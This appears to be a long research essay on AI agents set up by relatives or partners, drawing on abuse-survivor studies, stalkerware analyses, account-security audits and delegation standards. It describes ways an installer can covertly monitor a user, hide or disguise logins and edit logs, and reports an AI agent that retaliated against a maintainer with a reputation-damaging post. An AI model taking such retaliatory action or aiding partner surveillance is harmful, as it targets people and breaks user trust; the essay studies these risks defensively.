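| Ownership-based access | Owns or pays for her device or account, and uses that to watch her, cut her off or take the device away | Her husband reads the conversations on his computer, or stops paying for the model after a row |
| Account or device compromise | Gets into her own accounts through pressure, guesswork or an unlocked device | He makes her hand over her phone and gives the agent orders as if he were her |
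| Harmful messages or posts | Threatens or harasses her, her friends or her family | He has the agent message her all day |
| Exposure of private information | Publishes secrets or intimate images, or threatens to | He threatens to show her family something she told the agent |

Most of the attacks took little skill. Freed and colleagues call the typical abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who has logged in properly and does harm through ordinary menus and buttons. Participants often suspected more advanced attacks. Fifteen thought an abuser had put spyware on a device, usually because he knew more than he should have, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

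One survivor kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her partner told her the device needed an update, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. Maria's nephew will also tell her every few weeks, truthfully, that something needs an update.

Each number in this study is the number of participants who raised a subject. A case worker with a hundred clients counts once, the same as a survivor describing her own marriage, so the figures show what abusers do but not how often.

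### When the abuser owns the device

Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the devices their victims used. One survivor's husband had given her a phone registered in his name. She rang the phone company to change this, but it refused because the contract was his.

Even more participants, 27 in all, reported control of accounts. Many of these couples shared a family phone plan, and the abuser received the bills, which could list whom the survivor had called. Survivors said they hadn't realised how much the plan would let him see. In at least ten cases the abuser had given a phone or tablet to the couple's child, which kept him informed about the household after a separation. If he was legally entitled to contact the child, the mother might not be allowed to take the device away.

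These cases differ from hacking because the abuser breaks none of the service's rules. The phone company checked its records and correctly found that he was the customer. Under OpenClaw's security policy, Elena's husband would likewise be a trusted operator. Freed and colleagues point out that earlier research on shared accounts assumed an account's main user was also its owner, which is often untrue in abusive relationships.

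Diana Freed told the Boston radio station WBUR (2019) that survivors can't always remove an app or a home device. If the abuser set it up with himself in charge of the account, the survivor may not have the access needed to remove it. Elena would be in this position with an agent on her husband's computer.

An owner can also take the device away. One survivor said that "as soon as you argue, it's 'Give me my phone'", and at least eight victims had had a device destroyed. Professionals usually advise survivors to get their own device, but many can't afford one. A case worker described a woman whose partner pays for her phone and threatens to cut it off, and whose sick grandmother knows only that number. An agent could create a similar dependence. After six months, Elena's interview dates, her contacts and the agent's memory of what she told each recruiter might all be on a machine her husband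 can switch off.

### Tools with an innocent purpose

In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues automatically searched the web and app stores for software that a partner could use for surveillance, and used machine learning to sort the results. They identified several hundred apps. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022), summarising the work, describes some as explicit spyware and others as dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as finding a lost phone. Dozens were explicit spyware, but most were dual-use.

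Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues extended the search to 15 languages and 27 countries in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022). They collected more than 51,000 apps from Google's store and identified 854 as dual-use. A dual-use app can be harmless on most of the phones that have it, so this figure shows how many such apps are available but little about how much abuse takes place.

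Ordinary smart-home devices can also be used for abuse. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Abuse Vectors*, ran 25,000 Google searches and collected about 70,000 web pages. They examined 320 by hand, found 162 relevant and identified 32 types of device that people had used, or could use, to spy on or harass someone. Only seven were made for covert spying. The rest included doorbells, speakers and door locks.

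The researchers sort this abuse into covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. They think intended use may be the hardest to deal with, because the device is working as its makers meant it to. A weekly summary of Elena's email would probably count as intended use, since summarising email is one of the main reasons to have an agent.

This makes it hard to stop abuse by going after sellers. In 2020 Google banned stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone through their phone, from its app store. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind one such app, SpyFone, from the surveillance business and ordered it to delete the data it had collected. Such bans can work against a product sold for spying, but they don't cover a general-purpose assistant that a husband has deliberately misconfigured, and few people would want to ban every program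 that can read email.

### Advice for suspicious partners

Survivors can describe what happened to them, but often can't say how their partners learned to do it. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, looked for the answer in five public online forums with a total of more than 200,000 posts in almost 19,000 threads. Two of the forums consisted almost entirely of advertisements for spyware, apparently posted to raise the products' search rankings. The other three were for people dealing with a partner's infidelity.

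The researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each of three forums. Of the 750 threads, 370 discussed using technology to invade a partner's privacy. The share was 78% in a forum about investigative equipment, 51% in one about detecting deception, and 18% in a general support forum on Reddit.

People wanted to find out what a partner had already done, to watch what the partner did from then on, or to identify the person they suspected of having the affair. The suggestions they received fell into four groups:

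- tools that require physical access to the partner's device, car or home
- tools that don't, such as features of a shared phone plan or cloud account
- coercion and trickery
- paying someone else, usually a private investigator.

In about a third of the relevant threads, other users encouraged the person to start spying or go further. One thread began with a request for emotional support, and within an hour someone had replied with a list of ways to monitor the partner. Users in only a handful of threads warned that spying could ruin the relationship or lead to a criminal record.

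Some people planned their monitoring in advance. One poster who was about to change phone companies asked which was best for keeping tabs on a partner. The partner would presumably have seen only a new phone contract. A husband deciding where an agent runs and how it is paid for could also choose the options that make monitoring easiest, and Elena would see only a helpful assistant.

Tseng and colleagues studied public English-language forums, using data mostly from 2019 or earlier, and couldn't check whether posters did what they described. People who search for advice on spying are also a self-selected group. But the forums show that a partner without technical skill can find help, sometimes one to one. He might now also hire an installer, and a stranger who is paid 500 yuan to connect a wife's email would have little reason to ask whether she had agreed.

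### Access after a separation

An installer's access poses a different problem after a couple separates. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, draws on interviews with three abuse survivors and 17 advocates, who support survivors through court cases and safety planning. It reports 39 instances of abuse through connected devices and identifies 21 barriers to dealing with that abuse.

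Thirteen participants described hidden cameras. Eleven described cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the survivor knew about, often bought for a good reason or with her consent. Four described abusers who kept access to a camera or doorbell after moving out.

One survivor's partner had denied having access to their video doorbell, but the survivor found his phone on the list of authorised devices in the settings. The doorbell was linked to his account, and the company wouldn't unlink it without his password, even though he no longer lived there. Control of the smart light bulbs in the same house had to be settled in divorce court.

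Survivors also had trouble proving who had done what. An advocate described a woman whose partner harassed her through the thermostat. She was sure it was him, but the thermostat kept no record of who had changed the temperature. In another case, a judge at a restraining-order hearing asked the abuser for the thermostat's code, and the survivor was able to reset it. This worked because the code was all she needed. With an agent, a judge would need to know about the gateway token, the paired laptop and the scheduled jobs before asking for them.

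The sample is small and mostly from the American Midwest, and 17 of the 20 participants were describing other people's experiences. But the advocates had 148 years of experience between them, and their accounts agree with Freed and colleagues' main point that an abuser often needs only to keep access he already has.

### Why Android's defences achieved little

Android's years of privacy improvements make phones a good test of whether better permissions can stop an abusive installer. Users can now let an app see their location only while it is open, an icon appears when an app uses the microphone or camera, and an app that nobody has opened for months loses its permissions. In *Thwart Me If You Can*, Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) asked whether these changes had weakened stalkerware.

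Researchers analysed 8,421 app samples from the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance that includes security companies and survivors' organisations. Many were versions of the same app, leaving 3,143 distinct apps. The researchers searched the code for nine capabilities, such as reading messages and recording calls, and ran apps on simulated phones. About 91% of the samples could track location.

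The developers had clearly noticed Android's changes, but the researchers found little evidence that the changes had made the apps less capable. This was mainly because Android asks whoever is holding the phone for permission, and during set-up that is the installer. The apps showed the installer what to allow and which warnings to turn off. In 765 samples there was no monitoring, only a guide to installing the real app. Antivirus programs weren't a dependable defence either, since on average only 29% of them flagged a given sample.

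The result is less certain for newer phones. The collection ends in December 2022, before Android 14 brought stricter controls, and only 335 of the samples were built for Android 11 or later. Of those, 136 (41%) could still log calls, compared with 54% of the whole collection. The tighter rules may have had some effect, although Jadhav and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular apps in each group. They also examined only what the apps could do, so their results don't show what the apps did on victims' phones.

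Elena's husband has the same advantage. He can grant every permission on the first day, and later approval prompts would protect Elena only if they went to her and not to him.

### What is known about AI agents

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) include a short section on agents in *Invisible No More*, a Swansea University report on chatbots and violence against women and girls. They warn that an agent could gather personal information about a target, run a campaign of stalking or harassment, and take coercive action without anyone ordering each step.

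The one incident in that section involves an AI agent and a software maintainer, not a couple. The maintainer rejected code that the agent had submitted to his project. The agent then searched the web for information about him and published a blog post meant to damage his reputation and pressure him. This shows that an agent can collect personal details and use them against someone, but nobody had installed this agent for its victim, and it had no access to his accounts.

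This section contains no case of someone using an agent to abuse a partner, so the danger to Elena is inferred from abuse involving phones, apps and doorbells. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots of any kind and violence against women and girls, half of them about a single companion app. With so little research, a lack of published cases wouldn't be very reassuring.

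The inference from older tools is strongest for what an agent can do. Stalkerware developers had to find ways to read someone's messages, store them and send them to another person. An agent reads Elena's messages as part of its normal work, keeps its conversations with her, and can send a report to any channel its installer picks. It can also interpret what it reads for the installer. A husband with a phone bill has to work out for himself what the calls mean, but an agent could summarize his wife's week for him.

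Elena's agent already writes to recruiters in her name, which creates a further risk. Freed and colleagues heard about an abuser who pretended to be his partner, contacted her potential employers and sabotaged her meetings. If the person who installed Elena's agent used it to sabotage an interview, she might blame a software error.

It is less clear how many abusers would use an agent. A husband who knows the code to Elena's phone can read her messages without one, and abusers in these studies mostly used whatever was easiest. Location tracking was the most common capability in stalkerware, but an agent on a home computer can't track Elena's location unless someone has paired her phone, though he may learn a good deal about her whereabouts from her calendar. An agent therefore seems more likely to appeal to a partner who already runs the household's technology than to one who would have to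 learn how.

Elena also knows the agent exists, so she could keep some things from it. But familiarity can make people less careful. An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues that the survivors she worked with found a camera less alarming than a tracker on their car, because the camera was "hidden in plain sight".

A more important difference is that an AI model can refuse. Stalkerware does whatever its buyer selects, but under Anthropic's rules Claude shouldn't help an operator spy on a user. How much this protects Elena depends on whether the model recognises the spying. McGlynn and colleagues report tests in which chatbots gave the same help with stalking whether the request sounded curious, sounded affectionate or made the intention explicit. They add that filters which check one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over many. A request such as "Send me my wife's interview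 times so I can drive her" may be kind, and a model would have to know a lot about the marriage to tell when it isn't.

### The objection from care

Carers may find this insulting. Maria's nephew gave up his Sunday to help her, and he might stop helping if a system treats him like Elena's husband. Most of the helpers in LINK's survey said nobody else was helping, so he might be hard to replace.

The Android study has good evidence for this objection. Some stalkerware records what a person types by using Android's accessibility services, which can read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. Jadhav and colleagues found 600 samples that did this. Google can't just block these services, because some people can't use a phone without them. The study also lists elderly care apps among the legitimate tools that abusers have misused.

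Two estimates suggest that abusive installers aren't rare enough to ignore, but they don't establish how suspicious to be. Freed and colleagues cite an estimate that one in three women and one in six men in the United States experience partner violence during their lives. Refuge, a British domestic violence charity, estimated that about 95% of its cases involved technology, according to The Next Web, though this was years before today's agents. Refuge sees people who have already suffered abuse, so its estimate can't show what share of the people who set up technology for someone else are abusers.

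Researchers on abuse reply that a safeguard doesn't have to determine whether an installer means well. That judgment would be unreliable, partly because people change. Twenty-eight of Freed and colleagues' participants described victims who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good. An installer also may not understand his own conduct. In *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse*, Bellini drew on seven projects involving 152 abusive partners and found that they varied in how aware they were of the abuse, how far they had chosen it and whether they could stop. Asking installers to declare their intentions would therefore not identify a husband who sincerely believes he is protecting his wife.

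Freed and colleagues propose safety reviews in which an engineer uses a new feature as an abuser would, then looks for changes that would hinder abuse without much inconvenience to other users. Their example is an app that shows the user's recent locations on its opening page. Most people wouldn't miss the list, but it helps an abuser who picks up the phone. OpenClaw's default that lets one agent read another's conversations on the same gateway seems a good candidate for such a review. If it were off by default, some programmers would have to turn it on for their own agents, but Maria's nephew could still repair her gateway.

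Stephenson and colleagues want connected devices to record who did what, in a log that no user can delete. That would help an honest nephew as much as Maria, since it could show that he had fixed the gateway and left her messages alone. For Elena, it would work only if the log were stored where her husband couldn't edit it. He might also see in the log that she had been checking on him, and some abusers become more violent when they notice a change, a risk that specialist technology clinics help survivors plan for. The researchers acknowledge that logs can also be used for surveillance. Abusers in their study had used alarm and garage door records to tell when a partner left the house.

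They also suggest that everyone who lives in a home should be able to control its devices, and that anyone who moves out should lose control, with exceptions for children and guests. This rule would have helped the survivor with the doorbell. It doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it would give the wrong result for both Maria and Elena. Maria's nephew lives across town, so he would lose the access he needs to repair her agent, while Elena's husband would keep his access for as long as they shared a home. Basing access on the work to be done would suit both women better, because neither man needs to read a private conversation to restart a gateway.

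## Whether the principal can see who else has access

Maria can dismiss her nephew whenever she likes, but she won't think to remove his laptop's access to the gateway if she doesn't know it can still connect. Her right to control her agent has some practical force if she can find out who has access to it. Otherwise, the security engineers are closer to being right that control stays with whoever holds the keys.

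The obvious place for her to look is the service's account security page, which lists logins, devices and connected apps. Services tell people who suspect a break-in to check this page for anything unfamiliar.

### What survivors found on these pages

In *Account Security Interfaces*, Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) studied how people use these pages when someone else may be in their accounts. They worked with a New York clinic whose consultants give technology help to survivors of partner abuse. From 220 transcripts of consultations held between 2019 and 2022, they identified 96 in which a consultant and a survivor went through such pages together, and analysed 28 of them. Those 28 involved 22 survivors, 19 consultants and four services: Google, Facebook, Apple and WhatsApp.

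Consultants relied heavily on the pages. They often began with the list of devices, partly because few people can remember every device they have logged in on. One survivor opened Google's security check and found her husband's phone number listed as the recovery number. Another, who was getting divorced, took a screenshot as evidence every time her husband appeared as connected.

Many survivors hadn't known the pages existed. One learned that her abuser had been logged in to her Facebook account and reading her messages all along, and said she hadn't thought to check which devices were connected. Facebook spread the information over five pages, which users reached by two routes through the menus. Consultants also got lost, and one had to stop halfway because Facebook had changed its layout.

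Even people who found the right page struggled to match its entries to actual devices. One woman couldn't tell whether a listed device was hers or her husband's, because they both had the same kind. Another worried about a second iPhone, which was probably her own old phone, switched off and packed in a box. One computer can also appear twice if its owner uses two browsers. Sometimes an entry did make the answer clear, as when a survivor saw a phone located in her abuser's country.

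In the case closest to Maria's, a survivor read out that three apps had access to her data. One was Edison Mail, an email program she didn't recognise, and she wondered whether it had something to do with her abuser. Maria's Google account should list her agent in the same way, under whatever name her nephew gave the connection. Maria would probably leave its access in place, since she wants the agent to read her mail.

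But the program behind that entry stores some of what it reads. According to OpenClaw, its saved conversations can contain the output of tools, which in Maria's case would include emails. If her nephew reads them on his server, he doesn't contact Google, so Google has nothing to add to the page. The page could therefore be accurate and still show Maria only the app she approved, not her nephew's access to what it collected.

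### Logins that don't appear

Daffalla and colleagues also tested whether the pages were accurate. They set up accounts on the four services, acted as an abuser who could already log in, and checked what the victim would see. On every service they could either hide the login or disguise it.

Some logins never appeared in the lists, and others disappeared later. WhatsApp removed a linked device from its list as soon as the device logged out. Apple's list covered only Apple devices on which the operating system had handled the login. Someone who logged in through a browser therefore didn't appear there, though some browser logins triggered an email. Facebook kept a record of finished logins on one of its five pages, the one with the least detail.

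Disguising a device worked because services describe a device largely from details the device sends them. An abuser can change those details so that his computer looks like the victim's. This takes some knowledge of unusual settings but no special skill. The researchers reported the problem to all four services, and staff from Facebook, WhatsApp and Apple met with them to discuss fixes.

A well-meaning nephew wouldn't disguise his laptop, so it would appear under its real description. Maria would still have to know what kind of laptop he owns and look soon enough, because Google kept this record for only 28 days.

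### How common the problem is

Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues examined 100 services in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, because four could be unrepresentative. They worked down a May 2024 ranking of popular websites, keeping those in English where anyone could open an account without giving a card number or similar details. On each site, a researcher spent up to half an hour looking for any log or notice that could help a user tell whether someone else had accessed the account. The researchers then logged in from a second computer with a false device description, location and clock, and checked what the account's owner could see.

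They found nothing useful on 29 of the 100 services. Another ten had pages or notices that gave no details of a login, or only its time. The remaining 61 described the device or its location, but 41 of those (67%) accepted the false description. The other 20 described the second computer and did not accept this particular disguise.

Ordinary users are probably worse off, since few would search a website's menus for half an hour. Even the researchers found some of the pages confusing. Microsoft's page, for example, combined the records of several services without showing which of them a person had logged in to. But the survey covered only websites, so some services may show more in their phone apps. It also left out sites that ask for personal details, which probably excluded most banks, so it can't show how well Maria could check the account where she has most to lose.

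### A test with planted passkeys

These studies do not show whether someone who looks carefully can find and remove another person's access. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested this with passkeys, which many services now promote as a replacement for passwords.

A passkey is a pair of digital keys. The service stores one, and the other stays with the user, on a device or in a password manager. When the user logs in, the device signs a challenge from the service with its key, often after a fingerprint or PIN. This protects well against fake login pages because the user never types a secret that a thief could copy. But an account can have several passkeys, and anyone who has the password for a few minutes can add one from his own phone. That passkey will keep working after the owner changes the password. Maria's nephew might have added one during set-up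 to save himself typing.

The study had 31 participants: 13 local residents, 11 technical students and seven consultants from the clinic that took part in the earlier research. All had at least a bachelor's degree. They first practised creating and using a passkey. Then a researcher, playing a worried friend or client, asked them to look into an account that might have an intruder. The researchers had added a passkey from an iPhone and left the intruder logged in. Most participants had time for two of the three services (Google, PayPal and LinkedIn), for a total of 59 investigations.

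To secure an account fully, they had to remove the intruder's passkey, change the password and make sure the intruder's sessions had ended. Many didn't find the passkey until a researcher prompted them, and none of the 31 managed all three steps without help.

The services caused much of the difficulty. Google's security check, which is meant to guide people through securing an account, left out passkeys, so many participants completed it and wrongly thought they had finished. Google also gave almost identical labels to passkeys stored with the same provider. LinkedIn didn't email the owner when someone added a passkey. PayPal and LinkedIn told people who removed a passkey to delete it from the device as well, which they can't do if the device belongs to the intruder.

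Some participants removed every passkey and ended every session, including the owner's. If Maria did this, she would lock out an intruder, but also any helper she wanted to keep.

In most respects, the participants had an easier task than Maria would. They knew something might be wrong and had just learned what a passkey was. Maria's one advantage is that she knows which devices are hers, whereas the participants had to ask.

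### What OpenClaw's audit looks for

Maria's gateway has a built-in command called "security audit". According to OpenClaw's *Running the security audit*, it checks, among other things, whether strangers can message the agent, whether the gateway is open to the internet and whether other users of the machine can read its files. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists many possible findings and describes the list as incomplete. The last column below is an inference about Maria's nephew.

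| What the audit examines | What produces a finding | What it would show about the nephew |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | The token is blank or too short | Nothing, if he chose a long one |
| File permissions | Other accounts on the machine can read or change the files | Nothing, because he uses the account that owns them |
| Senders allowed to use elevated tools | The list lets in everyone, or has more than 25 entries | Nothing, if he is the only extra person |
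| Location of the files | They are in a synced folder, such as Dropbox | A warning, if he keeps them in one |
| Commands for paired devices | Someone has enabled the camera, screen, contacts or text messages | A warning about the setting, without saying who uses it |
| Shared conversations | Several people message the agent in one session | A warning, if he and Maria both do |

No check on the list reports who has a copy of the gateway token, which devices are paired or where scheduled jobs send their results. The audit could therefore find no problems even when the installer has access, if that access is valid and properly configured. OpenClaw's trust model treats the installer as a trusted operator, and the audit is meant to help an operator keep other people out.

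The warning about shared conversations comes closest to detecting the nephew. But OpenClaw's *Security CLI* explains that the recommended fix, giving each sender a separate session, is meant for cooperating users and does not isolate operators who don't trust each other. The nephew could also hide most findings by listing them in the configuration as accepted, but he can't hide the audit's notice that findings have been filtered. This is a good safeguard if a friend checks the server for Maria and knows what the notice means.

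According to OpenClaw, a separate command lists the paired devices. It should show the nephew's laptop, but not his server login or his copy of the token. A friend would therefore have to run both commands, read the scheduled jobs and find out who owns the hosting account. Most of this requires access to the server, and Maria would have to ask her nephew for the login.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists the steps an owner should take after a suspected break-in: read the logs and the relevant conversations, review recent changes to the settings, and run the audit again. These steps work when the suspect is an outsider. But if Maria suspects her nephew, she would have to rely on him to investigate himself, because all this evidence is on his machine.

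### Asking the agent

Maria might ask the agent who else can read her messages. If it reports that a job sends her nephew a summary every Sunday, she has something specific to check. An answer of "nobody" is much less useful, even if the model is honest.

The model has only the information that the gateway supplies and that its tools can find. If her nephew saved the server password on his laptop or told it to a neighbour, the model cannot detect this unless someone has written it down. Even so, it might run the audit for her and get a clean report. Its instruction files may also be wrong, or require it to keep some arrangements confidential.

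OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage in advance. In an OSV advisory about a flaw in the limits on how an agent can change its own settings, they state that their security model doesn't treat the agent as trusted. Since they don't trust the agent to guard its settings, Maria shouldn't treat its description of them as proof.

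### The gateway's own records

The gateway also keeps an activity log, which OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes. By default, the log records when the agent starts and finishes a piece of work and which tools it uses, but none of the content. A friend of Maria's who opened the log should see that the agent runs every Sunday at seven, but wouldn't be able to read the report there.

The log records messages only if someone turns that on. If it's on, the friend should also find that something went out each Sunday. The log replaces phone numbers with codes to protect privacy, but the same number always produces the same code and the key is in the same database, so the friend could test whether the code matches her nephew's number.

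It would be much harder to find out whether he had read her conversations. OpenClaw's *Audit records* lists eight kinds of event that the gateway collects, which cover stages in the agent's work, its use of tools and the handling of messages. None of them covers an operator opening an old conversation. A separate setting, off by default, adds details of who started a piece of work, but a shared token doesn't identify anyone, and a paired device shows only which device someone used. The records also expire after 30 days.

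OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing" in its log, since a crash or an overloaded queue can lose entries. The log is in a database on the server, so Maria's nephew, as the installer, could also deliberately delete a row, turn off logging or restore an older copy of the whole database. Even if he shows Maria a log with nothing suspicious in it, she has only his word that he hasn't edited it.

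### Records that the installer can't rewrite

One remedy is for somebody other than the nephew to keep the record. Google's list of connected apps is better evidence than anything on his server, because he can't edit Google's database. If he has Maria's password he can sign in as her, but he could remove the agent from the list only by withdrawing its access. However, each company can record only what happens on its own service. The hosting company could record every login to the server, which is the information Maria most needs, but it would normally show that record to its customer, her nephew. To help Maria, the company would have to let a customer name another person who can view the logins, and tell that person if the customer removes them.

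The gateway could also keep a log that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed. Each new entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changed or deleted an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate every later code, so the log is convincing only if someone else regularly saves the latest code. Maria's phone could save it every evening. If someone later rewrote the entries before a saved code, the recalculated codes would no longer match the ones on her phone.

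Such a log would preserve only what the gateway recorded. If the nephew opened the database file directly, the gateway might not record it. OpenClaw recommends an external system for anyone who needs a complete archive, but that would help Maria only if the system belonged to someone other than her nephew.

With notices, Maria doesn't have to check for herself who has access. But most services would email her a warning about a new login, and her agent reads her email. The agent might file the warning with the newsletters before she sees it, and an installer who wanted to hide something could tell it to. A text message doesn't help if the nephew entered his own number for security alerts. The notice has to reach Maria by a route that neither the agent nor the installer handles, such as a text to a number she has confirmed herself or a letter from her bank.

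People also ignore notices. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite research by Markert and others in which about 80% of people took no protective step, such as resetting their password, after a warning about a suspicious login. The wording probably matters a lot. Maria can do little with "New sign-in on Mac", but she would know what has changed and whom to ask if the notice read "A laptop called Daniel's MacBook can now read your conversations and change your assistant's instructions".

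A notice that precise needs a reliable way to identify the laptop. Serial numbers would work, and Maria could compare them with the number on her own phone. But a website that could read serial numbers could also track people, which browser makers and researchers have spent decades trying to prevent. Daffalla and colleagues suggest in their 2023 study that a device could report a lasting identity in a form that only the account's user can read. The service would store the entry but couldn't use it for tracking. Encrypted access logging, the subject of a 2025 USENIX Security paper, is based on this idea.

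If Google kept a log like this, it would record the nephew's laptop signing in to Maria's account, and only Maria could unlock it. This would require support from operating systems and websites, which in 2023 had no identifiers of this kind. Maria would also have to be the only person with the key, and her nephew may have a copy if he set up her phone as well. Google's log would still record her agent as one server, however many people could log in to that server.

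### The same page in an abuser's hands

Better records can harm the person they are meant to protect. If Elena's husband knows the code to her phone, he can open every page she can. A list of logins with times and places could show him that she used a computer at the library or at her sister's house. Anyone with permission to read the gateway's logs can also read its identity records, and he has that permission because he runs the gateway.

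Daffalla and colleagues point out that making security pages easier to find also helps an abuser, who could use them to lock out the rightful owner. They suggest asking for another proof of identity before showing detailed logs. That would stop someone who picks up an unlocked phone, but not a husband who can make his wife enter the code. They also suggest making detailed logs optional, with a permanent notice of when someone last switched them on or off. The notice would help Maria if her nephew had turned logging off, but Elena's husband could learn from it that she had turned logging on.

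Recording less in the log would reduce the harm. Elena needs to know that someone opened her conversations on Tuesday from a particular computer, but she doesn't need a second copy of what she wrote or a record of where she was at the time. Even a brief log carries some risk for her, so she should be able to check it from a device her husband can't reach, such as one at an advice service, without leaving an entry he can see.

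### How to test whether Maria can find out

The passkey study suggests how researchers could test a design. They would recruit people like Maria, including some without degrees or technical friends, and give each a working agent that a researcher had installed. The researcher would leave behind a random selection of forms of access, such as a paired laptop, a passkey, a recovery number, a calendar token, a server login and a weekly report. Nobody would warn the participants that anything was wrong. After using the agent for a few weeks, each participant would list who could read their messages, who could give the agent orders and who could switch it off.

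Some participants should get an agent with no leftover access. Otherwise a person who suspects everybody would get a perfect score, as would a design that frightens people into removing everything. The researchers would count false accusations as well as missed access, because Maria could lose a good helper over a misread entry. In some of the installations, the installer should also try to hide the access he kept.

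The most important result would be the share of people who find every route, since her nephew needs only one. Suppose there are six routes, and a participant has an independent 80% chance of spotting each. On average, people would find almost five, but only about 26% would find all six. The researchers should also repeat the test after the installer returns for a repair, such as fixing the gateway, because the repair may make a complete list out of date.

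## Whether help can be given without handing over the keys

If Maria finds and closes every way her nephew can get in, nobody will be able to repair her agent. Her choice is this stark only because the login that restarts the gateway also opens her conversations. If her nephew could have a limited role that she could see and that expired on a known date, carers and abuse researchers would have much less to disagree about.

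### A separate login for the helper

A proxy account gives the helper a separate login and limits what they can see and do. In Latulipe's examples, a carer might see the chequing account but not the savings, pay only existing payees, or send no more than $200 at a time. She says the technology is straightforward, but that Canada's banks and credit unions don't offer these accounts.

Havens (2024), in *Designing Behavioural Nudges to Encourage Financial Propriety of Older Adult Proxies*, built a working imitation of a Canadian bank's website and had 21 people try it. Ten were older adults who helped another older adult with banking, six were older adults who neither gave nor received such help, four were younger helpers, and one worked at a bank. All of them played a delegate, moving money between accounts, sending transfers, paying bills and managing the list of payees, while a banner on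 the page named the person they were banking for.

Everyone liked the idea of proxy accounts, partly because the existing arrangements made honest people feel they were doing something criminal. Five of the 14 helpers had set up online banking by posing as the older adult, with that person's permission. One, while abroad for three months, had to put an old SIM card back in the phone to receive security codes for a mother-in-law's account. With a proxy account, these helpers could have used their own names. One participant also thought a narrow role would suit helpers who don't want too much responsibility.

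The prototype included 11 behavioural nudges, which are interface features that steer people without stopping them. Havens chose them based on the theory that a helper with routine access may take a little extra as compensation, and that the sums can grow if nobody notices.

The nudge closest to Maria's problem hid the older account owner's transactions until the delegate confirmed a message saying the owner would be told. Of the 14 participants who came across it, 12 clicked straight through because they wanted to double-check the payments. It therefore did little to keep the account private, though in a real bank the owner would at least have been told. Participants preferred the notices sent to the owner about large payments and new payees. Seven out of eight liked a prompt to upload a receipt, and the eighth said helpers had enough to do. A feature that made delegates list their tasks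 at login, then questioned them if they did anything else, mostly annoyed people.

*Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* (Havens and Latulipe, 2024) concludes only that some nudges may have the potential to encourage good conduct. The evidence is participants' opinions about nudges. The study didn't compare delegates who saw nudges with delegates who didn't, and measuring real misconduct was beyond its scope. Participants who imagined a malicious helper expected him to ignore every nudge, and they had more faith in firm limits.

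Several problems remained. Many older people don't use the channels that banks send notices through, so participants suggested letters, phone calls or a second delegate. A spending limit could also block an urgent payment while the helper waited for the bank to raise it. One helper pointed out that the owner may stop wanting alerts as trust grows, which makes the owner easier to rob. The largest problem for Maria is that the prototype began with the proxy account set up and suitable limits in place. Somebody has to choose those limits, and in her family it would probably be her nephew.

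The need for something like this isn't limited to Canada. In the UK replication, *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'*, Polly Barber and three colleagues studied older adults themselves and ran workshops where participants helped design new banking services for older adults and their helpers. The workshops revealed barriers to older adults banking alone, and the researchers recommend services that are flexible and easy to learn and log in to. Such replications are rare. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) found only 24 replications, including this one, across 13 publication venues, and none was an exact repeat.

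Easy login matters because Maria's family will probably keep typing her password if a proxy account takes longer to open.

### Delegating to a program, step by step

An agent can have a limited role too. Suppose Maria wants hers to manage her calendar, and the calendar service supports every part of the process:

1. On her own phone, Maria asks to connect the calendar, and the agent's set-up page sends her to the calendar service.
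2. She signs in there herself.
3. The service names the agent and lists what it wants to do. Maria lets it read and change appointments, but not her contacts.
4. The service issues a token that covers appointments only and expires in 90 days.
5. Each time the agent uses the token, the service checks the date and whether the request is within the limits.
6. Maria can cancel the token from her account at any time, and the service can cancel it if the agent misbehaves.

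The limits in this process are on the service's computers, where her nephew can't edit them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that builds on existing login systems. Besides a token's permissions, a service could check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has allowed the action. In one example, an agent books a flight, and the booking service stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself. The user then doesn't have to give the model a card number and trust it to keep to a budget. An agent could also have separate credentials for work and home, so that a service could refuse to let it use a work document to fill in a personal form.

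Standards for this are still incomplete. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "Allow this app" pages, assumes that a person is there to consent and that access passes directly to one program. When developers use it unchanged for agents, the agent may reuse the person's own token or hold a key that gives it far too much access. Permission is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another, for instance if Maria's agent asks a travel agent's software to book a taxi. As of April 2026, no production-ready standard let every service in such a chain trace the permission back to Maria.

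*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a way to fill that gap. Whoever delegates would have to consent explicitly and could never pass on more permission than they had. It also recommends time limits. If Maria had given her nephew access only to her calendar, an agent he connected under these rules couldn't read her email.

### When the installer does the signing in

If Maria's nephew has her phone that Sunday or knows her password, he can defeat all of this at the second step by signing in as her and agreeing to everything. The service records that Maria consented, and every later check confirms it. The rule against passing on extra permission doesn't help, because he never appears in the chain.

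South and colleagues suggest tying the credential to the person's email account or to a more robust digital identity. An email account offers little protection if the nephew can open it. A face scan would be harder for him to get past alone, but Maria would probably look into the camera if he asked her to.

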